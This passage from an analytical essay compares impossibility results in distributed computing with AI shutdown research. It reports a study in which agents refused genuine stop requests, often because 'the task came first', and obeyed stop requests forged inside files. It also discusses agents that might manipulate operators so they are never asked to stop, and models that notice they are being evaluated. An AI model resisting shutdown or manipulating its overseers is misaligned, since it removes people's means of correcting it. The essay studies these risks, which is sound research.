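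A commenter on the post objected that people who worry about shutdown have predicted this. The commenter argued that shutdown gets in the way of almost any task, so a capable system will have a reason to avoid it, and that instructions can't cover every harmful action that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that wanting to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment was no longer evidence of such a tendency.

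Thornley's first theorem requires only that the agent prefer the outcome in which it keeps running, not that it have a drive to survive. A model trying to finish its maths problems may well have that preference, and may no longer have it once the prompt puts shutdown first. The results are therefore compatible with the theorem, but they also suggest that a single sentence can change a current model's preferences. A preference that researchers infer under one prompt may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour under another.

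*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of situations. The study inserted a request to stop into recorded sessions of AI agents working on software, then noted whether the model stopped, postponed, refused, or first asked for a check of the request's digital signature. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, in 3.6 per cent of those based on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and in 1.4 per cent of those based on recorded conversations with real developers.

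Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check. In some of these, they hid a fake request to stop in files or query results that the agent read, where the correct response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stops on fake requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
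| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Part of this problem resembles distributed computing. Without signatures, an agent can't tell its operator's request from a forged one, so it risks ignoring real requests or obeying fake ones. Gemini rarely ignored a real request but obeyed most of the fake ones, while Qwen did the reverse. Signatures helped, as they do in the Byzantine generals problem, but the improvement may not come from the signatures alone, because the instructions for using them also told the models who their operator was and how to stop.

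The remaining cases, which missing information doesn't explain, look more like the conflict between goals that Thornley describes. In the developer conversations, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had asked for a check and learned that the request was genuine. The most common reason models gave there was that the task came first. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a session to 1.2 per cent near the end, partly because models said they had nearly finished.

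Still, ShutdownMod doesn't test his theorems directly. In his model, the agent shuts down automatically when somebody presses the button, and the question is whether the agent will influence if the button gets pressed. Biyani and colleagues measured whether models stop after being asked to. They acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals given to the models in the session, and goals acquired in training might produce more resistance.

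Cullen and colleagues' multiple-choice questions come closer to Thornley's premises. After ordinary training, the models answered them much like agents that maximize an average score, although the tasks described were imaginary.

The results may also depend on whether the tested models recognized that they were being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for the developer conversations, about the same as for transcripts of real use. These estimates don't measure what the tested models themselves recognized.

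### When the assumption fails

Paxos stalls when its timing assumption fails and resumes when the network recovers. Shutdown differs because it is itself a means of recovery. If an agent only seems indifferent to shutdown and is capable enough to resist it, people may lose the tool they would have used to correct the agent.

That danger depends on what the agent can do. In ShutdownMod's benchmark tests, the researchers blocked the commands that models proposed, so a refusal had no effect. Operators of an ordinary coding agent can also end its program from outside, whatever the model outputs. The fourth condition therefore holds for many agents today, but may not hold for the powerful ones that Thornley has in mind.

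Paxos gives up progress before it gives up consistency. An agent designed on the same principle would become useless before it became uncontrollable. The proposals for shutdown differ in how close they come to this:

| Proposal | What it relies on | If that is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that want to shut down | Good work is their quickest way to be switched off | They may threaten people, but still aim to stop |
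| Ranked objectives | The agent has learned each objective accurately | The guarantee weakens in proportion to the error |
| Utility indifference | The bonus for shutdown is correct | A small error gives the agent little to gain |
| POST | The agent has no preference about when it shuts down | It may give something up to influence shutdown |
| Uncertainty about the goal | The agent expects its user to decide better | It acts without asking |
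| A step limit enforced from outside | The agent can't get round the software | It keeps running |

Agents that want to shut down come closest to Paxos, because they aim to stop. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) treat these agents' incentive to manipulate people as a major challenge but argue that it is not so serious. That is plausible if the agent can do little harm before somebody shuts it down, but a threat from an agent that controls something dangerous would be more serious.

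The guarantee from Nayebi's ranked objectives weakens gradually as the agent's errors grow. Under his formula for a single round, the probability of a violation is at most *C* × (*a* + 4*b*), where *a* is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, *b* is the largest error in its estimate of its total score, and *C* depends on the gaps between the weights. With weights of 640, 402, 401, 400 and 1, and the same range of task scores as before, *C* is about 0.07. If the agent plans perfectly, its estimate must never be wrong by more than about 0.036 points, on a scale of roughly 2,900, to keep this limit below 1 per cent. An error ten times larger raises the limit to 10 per cent.

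This is better than a guarantee that disappears at the first mistake, but it requires high precision even in unusual situations.

The off-switch game may fail less visibly. If the agent becomes wrongly certain of what its user wants, it will stop asking in exactly the cases where people need it to ask.

### Warnings and guides to design

Some researchers read impossibility results mainly as warnings. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than 40 such results and calls them "guidelines, reminders, and warnings". It concludes that limits on what anyone can prove rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. Its table has no theorem from distributed computing, although one of its five categories is indistinguishability, which includes Armstrong's result on preferences. It lists the claim that an AI can't be made safely interruptible as proved only under limited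 assumptions. Brcic and Yampolskiy also say that impossibility results don't in themselves point to solutions, but in distributed computing the search for such a result has sometimes led to a solution, as it did when Lamport found Paxos.

Remmelt Ellen goes further in *The Control Problem*, suggesting that lasting control of a self-sufficient AI may be as impossible as perpetual motion. To control its effects on the world, such an AI would have to detect and model them, simulate what comes next, compare the result with its values and make corrections. Each step has limits. Ellen asks whether funders who have bet tens of millions of dollars on a solution should spend a few million investigating whether one exists.

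Ellen's list of goals that proved impossible includes a data store that is always consistent, available and tolerant of partitions, which the CAP theorem rules out. Agarwal also cites CAP, as a precedent for the three-way conflict in certification. But CAP didn't stop engineers from building distributed databases that are rarely unavailable, such as Google's Spanner. Ellen could answer that a system which nearly always works isn't good enough when a failure could kill everyone. The stronger objection is that Ellen's post contains no formal proof. Brooker, who credits Lynch's survey with first showing him the value of impossibility proofs, stresses that nobody can understand such results without the models behind them. Until Ellen's argument has an exact model, designers can't tell which of its assumptions they might change.

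In *How theory can help AI safety*, the research group Dovetail hopes for "disproofs of practicality". Chaos theory, for example, gives forecasters a strong reason not to try to predict the weather a month ahead. It also led to methods for finding which changes would make a chaotic system predictable, much as work after FLP identified which assumptions would make consensus possible. Dovetail hopes that a mathematical description of a corrigible agent would give engineers a similar reason to build one. The essay doesn't mention distributed computing.

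Other alignment researchers borrow methods from theoretical computer science because they can't yet experiment on the systems that worry them most. One method is to prove that even an easier version of a problem has no solution. Another is to show that a whole type of argument can't settle a question. In AI safety, for example, the claim that a highly capable system could have almost any goal rules out arguments that capability alone will make AI safe.

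*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes restricting what people build, because no program can determine for every possible AI whether its outputs will always be acceptable. Designers can start with components that they have proved safe, combine them only in ways that preserve the proof, and require every system to halt. They can also add a filter that checks each output and replaces an unacceptable one with a harmless default. This resembles what engineers did after FLP, since it drops the assumption that the method must work for every system. However, someone must still define "acceptable" for the filter. An agent that runs a model repeatedly also needs its own limit, because a loop of steps that each halt may never end.

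Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves lower bounds on the communication that people and AI systems need to agree on a set of values. The problem looks like consensus, but none of the participants is faulty, and the proofs come from the study of communication costs. In the worst case, *N* participants who must agree on *M* values to within ε need to exchange at least a constant times

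*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε)

bits. Nayebi concludes that designers can't encode all human values and should choose a small set.

The formula by itself only weakly supports that advice. If we ignore the constant, ten participants who must agree on five values to within 0.001 need about 5,000 bits. With 500 values they need 500,000, which is only about 60 kilobytes. The amount of communication becomes a serious problem when the number of values is astronomically large, or when there are many possible situations. For a narrower class of protocols, Nayebi proves a bound that also grows with the number of situations. If there are a million situations and the participants' initial beliefs differ by 0.1 on his scale, agreement on five values takes about 50 million bits, and a chatbot can face far more situations than that. Choosing fewer values reduces the communication only in proportion. Nayebi's other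 recommendation, to focus on the situations that matter most for safety, follows more directly from this bound.

Nayebi cites these lower bounds as a reason for seeking a small set of values, which led him to the five ranked objectives in his design. Burrows, also writing as a designer, made the same kind of statement about FLP and Chubby. But Google was already using Chubby when Burrows described it, whereas Nayebi proved both the bounds and the properties of his design himself, and reports no experiments with it.
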